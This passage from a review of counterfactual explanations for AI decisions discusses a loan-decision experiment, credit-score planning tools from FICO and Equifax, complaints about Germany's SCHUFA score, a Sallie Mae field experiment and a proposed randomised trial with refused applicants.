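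One group of 48 decided without any AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four other groups saw the same information plus an explanation, which was either similar past applications, a SHAP attribution, a rule or three counterfactuals from DiCE. The AI was 83% accurate on its test data, but Cau and Spano chose the eight applications so that it was right about only five.

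Cau and Spano had expected attribution explanations to lead to the most accurate decisions, but found no clear evidence of this. The counterfactual group did slightly better than people without AI. Its odds of a correct decision were about 1.5 times as high, which would raise someone who otherwise got half the decisions right to about 60%. But the p-value was .0149, above the threshold of .01 that Cau and Spano had set in advance because they were testing several hypotheses, so the result is promising but not established.

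Cau and Spano then compared the applications the AI got right with those it got wrong. They conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct recommendations and made those decisions feel easier. However, their accuracy figures suggest that counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong. If wrong recommendations are the baseline in their statistical model, as their description implies, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 in those cases and made almost no difference when the AI was right.

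On that reading, the result resembles Lee and Chew's, in which students also improved mainly on cases with wrong advice. It is still surprising, because the comparison group had no AI, and a wrong recommendation should, if anything, make people do worse than no recommendation. Participants might have learned from the counterfactuals which features mattered, but the result could also be due to chance, since each participant saw only three applications with wrong recommendations.

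The AI's confidence had a stronger effect than any of the explanations. When its confidence was high, the odds that participants agreed with it were about 3.4 times as high as when its confidence was low. In this experiment, however, the AI's confidence was high for two of the three applications it got wrong and only two of the five it got right. A lender that displays a confidence figure next to a counterfactual would therefore need to check that the figure is reliable, because staff may give it more weight than the explanation. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than attribution explanations.

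These results may not apply to loan officers. In Lee and Chew's study, wrong advice reduced the students' accuracy more than the therapists', and counterfactuals helped the students more, according to the study's counts of decisions. If the same pattern holds in lending, experienced staff would need less protection from bad recommendations but might reject more good ones. Loan officers also work under their employer's rules and may have to justify overruling the model, which could make them follow it despite doubts. They can ask an applicant for missing documents, while Cau and Spano's participants had only the information on the screen.

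The experiment also measured accuracy by whether participants' accept-or-reject answers matched the dataset, not by whether borrowers repaid. If the original lender had rejected a good borrower out of caution, a participant who recognised this and approved the loan would have lost her bonus.

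## Evidence from systems in use

Participants in an experiment cannot reapply for an invented loan, so to find out whether counterfactuals help people get credit, repay it or stay healthy, researchers have to study the explanations that lenders, hospitals and apps give their own customers or patients. Interviews from 2019 suggest that few organisations were then giving customers or patients explanations of any kind.

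Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) found in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* that the most common readers of explanations were the engineers who built the models and wanted to find faults in them. The researchers spoke to about 30 people from roughly 20 organisations about how they used explanations, and to about 20 data scientists who didn't yet use them. Of the eight examples the paper lists, six used attribution explanations and only one used counterfactuals. The readers were engineers in five cases and professionals such as loan officers in the other three, so none of the explanations went to the person the decision was about.

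The counterfactual example concerned applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The organisation hoped to flag errors in an application and explain how to correct them. This is a promising use because an applicant can correct a form without earning more or getting healthier. But the readers of these explanations named in the paper are engineers, and the paper does not report any effect on applicants. The engineers could also use the average distance between inputs and their counterfactuals to compare how robust different models were.

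Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a misleading pattern. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some kinds of explanation took too long to compute or risked revealing private data. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they may not have been typical. The interviews took place before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and the AI Act, so they can't show what organisations do now.

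### Credit-score simulators

Borrowers can already use credit-score simulators, which are closely related to counterfactual explanations and estimate how an action would change someone's score. FICO (2026) launched one in February for the scores that American mortgage lenders use most. A subscriber chooses an action, such as paying down a card or applying for new credit, and sees the estimated effect. American Express offers a FICO simulator free, even to people without one of its cards (*FICO Score Simulator from MyCredit Guide*).

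These simulators return a score for a change the user proposes, whereas a counterfactual method starts from the desired result. With enough trial and error, a user could reach the same answer, but wouldn't know whether a smaller change would have been enough.

Optimal Path, from the credit bureau Equifax, does start from the desired result. According to Equifax's *Optimal Path (API)*, a product sheet for lenders, the user enters a target score and a period of 3 to 12 months. The tool returns nine tasks for the coming month, with the points each might add, and updates them every 30 days. The sheet gives these examples:

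| Task for the next 30 days | Present value | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce overdue debt by $100 | $400 | 0.84 |
| Lower credit use to 28% of the limit | 30% | 2.5 |
| Make no new applications for credit | 1 in the last two years | 0.22 |

The sheet also includes an estimate that a full month's tasks might add 4 points. At that rate, a user would need about four months to gain 15 points.

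In November 2025, the personal finance company Kikoff announced that it would offer Optimal Path to more than a million customers (Kikoff, 2025). Three months later, Equifax made the tool free to American consumers through its own app (Equifax, 2026).

Equifax's data scientists described a method for this kind of planning in 2019. Miller, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Path Planning for Consumer Credit Score Improvement*, look for the smallest change that reaches the target, as Wachter and colleagues do, but they measure size differently. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much the feature varies between people. Miller and colleagues use how much it usually changes in one person's record from month to month. If the features change independently and their average monthly change is zero, the distance is:

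d(x, x′)² = sum over features k of ((x′ₖ − xₖ) / sₖ)²

Here sₖ is the standard deviation of the monthly changes in feature k. For example, the age of a person's oldest card differs by decades between people, so an extra five years might look like a modest change under the first measure. Under the second measure the change is very large, because no card can age five years in a month. The full method also allows for features that change together, such as card balance and credit use, and calculates typical changes separately for groups of similar consumers.

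Miller and colleagues built a prototype with records from a 1% sample of American consumers for January and February 2018, and the product may work differently. Their distance measure is a sensible answer to the problem of advice about the past, but it measures what usually changes rather than what people can choose to change. For example, credit use also falls when a card company raises a limit, which makes credit use look easy to lower in the record of monthly changes.

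The providers promise little about the accuracy of their tools. Optimal Path plans how to raise a user's VantageScore 3.0, a competitor to the FICO score, and calculates the gains with an approximation of that score. Equifax warns that the actual score may differ even if the user completes every task, so the plan may not be valid for the score itself. According to FICO's *Terms of Use*, its simulator approximates the effect of an action if the user's situation is "reasonably typical" and everything else stays the same. The second condition assumes that features are independent, which also causes problems for counterfactuals.

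A higher score also doesn't guarantee a loan. FICO points out that it makes no credit decisions, and lenders set their own thresholds. Someone who reaches her VantageScore target may apply to a lender that uses a FICO score instead.

### Complaints about a transparent score in Germany

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, describes its new score as completely transparent. The score is the sum of points for twelve criteria and comes with an explanation tool. Consumers and companies see the same figure. Consumers could in principle use the points to work out their own counterfactuals.

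*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints from March to May 2026. One person complained that consumers could not see which factors had changed a score or how to raise it. Others objected to losing points for moving home or switching to a cheaper provider, and some felt they had to avoid such changes. A customer who keeps an expensive bank account to protect her score may be accepted for credit without becoming more likely to repay, since the extra fees leave her with less money for repayments.

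The federation's advisers record especially striking cases, so the complaints don't show how common these problems are. Many companies still used older scores. SCHUFA reported that about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new one, and expected about 50% by the end of 2026. Until the rest switch, a consumer may try to improve a score that her lender doesn't use.

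### What providers have measured

In their February 2026 announcements, Equifax and FICO didn't report how many users reached their targets, got a loan or repaid it. CreditXpert, which sells planning tools to mortgage lenders, reports that borrowers were over 50% more likely to reach a higher score band if their loan officer used both of its tools instead of one.

This is weak evidence that the tools caused the improvement. Loan officers chose when to use both tools, and may have used both for the most motivated borrowers or those closest to the next band. Everyone in the comparison had a plan from at least one tool, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without a plan. The figure also covers only scores, not loans or repayment.

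### Telling borrowers their credit scores

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) is a much stronger study of a simpler kind of information. It reports a field experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. From June 2015, all of them could see their FICO score on the lender's website. Every quarter, the lender also emailed about 90% of them, chosen at random, to tell them that the score was available and how to find it. The control group received no emails about the score.

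During the first year, 32% of the people who got emails looked at their score page, 8 percentage points more than in the control group. The table shows the effects after one year. The last column is the estimated effect on people who looked only because of the emails.

| Outcome | Effect of sending emails | Estimated effect of viewing the page |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account at least 30 days late | −0.7 percentage points | −9.0 percentage points |
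| FICO score | +0.7 points | +8.2 points |
| Had a score in the high-risk (subprime) range | −0.4 percentage points | −5.1 percentage points |

For every 1,000 borrowers who received emails, about seven fewer had a late account, a reduction of 4%. The figures in the last column are larger because they are calculated as if the whole effect came from the extra 8% who looked at the page (0.7 divided by 0.08 is about 9). If the emails also reminded people who never opened the page to pay their bills, the figures in that column are too high. But repeated reminders don't seem to have mattered much, since borrowers whose emails stopped after three quarters were doing about as well a year later as those who kept receiving them. The effects largely lasted for the two years of the study.

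The experiment shows that cheap, personal information from a lender can improve repayment. But the page showed borrowers their score on a scale with two reason codes, and didn't tell them what change would lead to a different score or decision, so the experiment didn't test counterfactuals. The researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the score from that of the reason codes, and the control group could see the same page by logging in. The borrowers already had loans, so they weren't responding to a refusal.

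In a survey of some of the borrowers, people who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at identifying actions that improve creditworthiness. This suggests that they changed their behaviour because they learned their scores. A counterfactual is supposed to help by telling people what to do, and this experiment provides no evidence on whether that would have any further effect.

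### How often researchers test explanations on people

Field evidence is lacking partly because many researchers never test their methods on people. Counts of those who do test them vary widely, mostly because the counting rules differ.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 117 papers on counterfactuals, covering 100 distinct methods. Of these papers, 36 (31%) reported a user study. In 25 (21%), users tested the particular method proposed in the paper, although Choudhury and colleagues quote the 21% figure for user tests of any kind. Only seven papers compared one method with another. The other user studies mostly tested whether a counterfactual was better than no explanation, which doesn't help a lender choose a method.

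*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower figure for explainable AI in general. The researchers searched a large database for English-language papers, excluding reviews, with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, and found 18,254. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read only those 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

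The true figure is probably much higher. The search could have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned "a survey of 39 nurses and physicians", because that wording contains none of the search phrases. The total also includes papers that apply existing methods without claiming to improve them. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which tested their explanations on users. Suh and colleagues' closer reading of the 128 studies is more informative than the headline figure. Thirteen studies didn't report how many people took part, many used students in place of the intended users, and some compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one.

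Even a perfect count of papers would be weak evidence about effects in practice, because a study of which explanation ten students prefer would count the same as a trial with thousands of borrowers.

### A field trial that would fill the gap

A lender could run a decisive trial with applicants it has refused. It would first ask all of them which features they can't change, then choose at random what to send each person in addition to the reason codes that American law requires.

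| Group | Added to the reason codes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Shows what happens under present practice |
| B | General advice of similar length | Shows the effect of a longer, more encouraging letter |
| C | The nearest counterfactual | Tests the standard method |
| D | Two plans for the coming months, using only features the person can change | Tests advice adapted to the person |

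Comparing group C with group B would show whether a specific target helps more than general encouragement. Group D would test whether the advantages of personal plans and of several options found in laboratory studies also occur in real life. The analysis would have to keep people for whom the program finds no plan, since a real lender would have such applicants too.

After 12 months, the lender would count how many people had reapplied and how many had received a loan. After another 12 months, it would check how many were repaying on time. Credit bureau records would include loans from other lenders, and Homonoff and colleagues have used such records to follow borrowers for two years. The lender should also record who made the suggested change and whether its current model then approved them. Otherwise, a disappointing result could mean that people ignored the advice or that they followed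 it and it failed.

The analysis has to include everyone who received a letter, not only those who got loans. Suppose that groups A and C each have 1,000 people. In group A, 200 get loans and 20 of them default, while in group C, 250 get loans and 35 default. The counterfactuals have then led to 35 more repaid loans (215 compared with 180) and 15 more defaults, which the lender and its regulator could weigh against each other. An analysis of borrowers alone would show only that the default rate rose from 10% to 14%, which would make the counterfactuals look harmful.

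The trial would need about 6,500 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the share who get a loan, if the true shares were 20% and 22%. It would need about 45,000 per group to detect an effect on late payments as small as the one from Sallie Mae's emails, and a large lender could recruit enough people for either.

A similar trial could test a diabetes app. The app would send half of its users general advice about food and exercise, and the other half a counterfactual plan for their next meals. Both groups would get the same number of messages. Over three months, the researchers would compare how long each group's glucose stayed in the target range and how many dangerously low readings each group had. They would have to use the monitor's readings, not the model's forecasts.

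A hospital would do better to randomise by ward than by patient, since a doctor who learns something from one patient's counterfactual will remember it when she treats the next. It would need to record treatment decisions and patients' health. It would also need to analyse correct and incorrect alerts separately to see whether the explanations reduced over-reliance on the model or only made staff ignore it more often.
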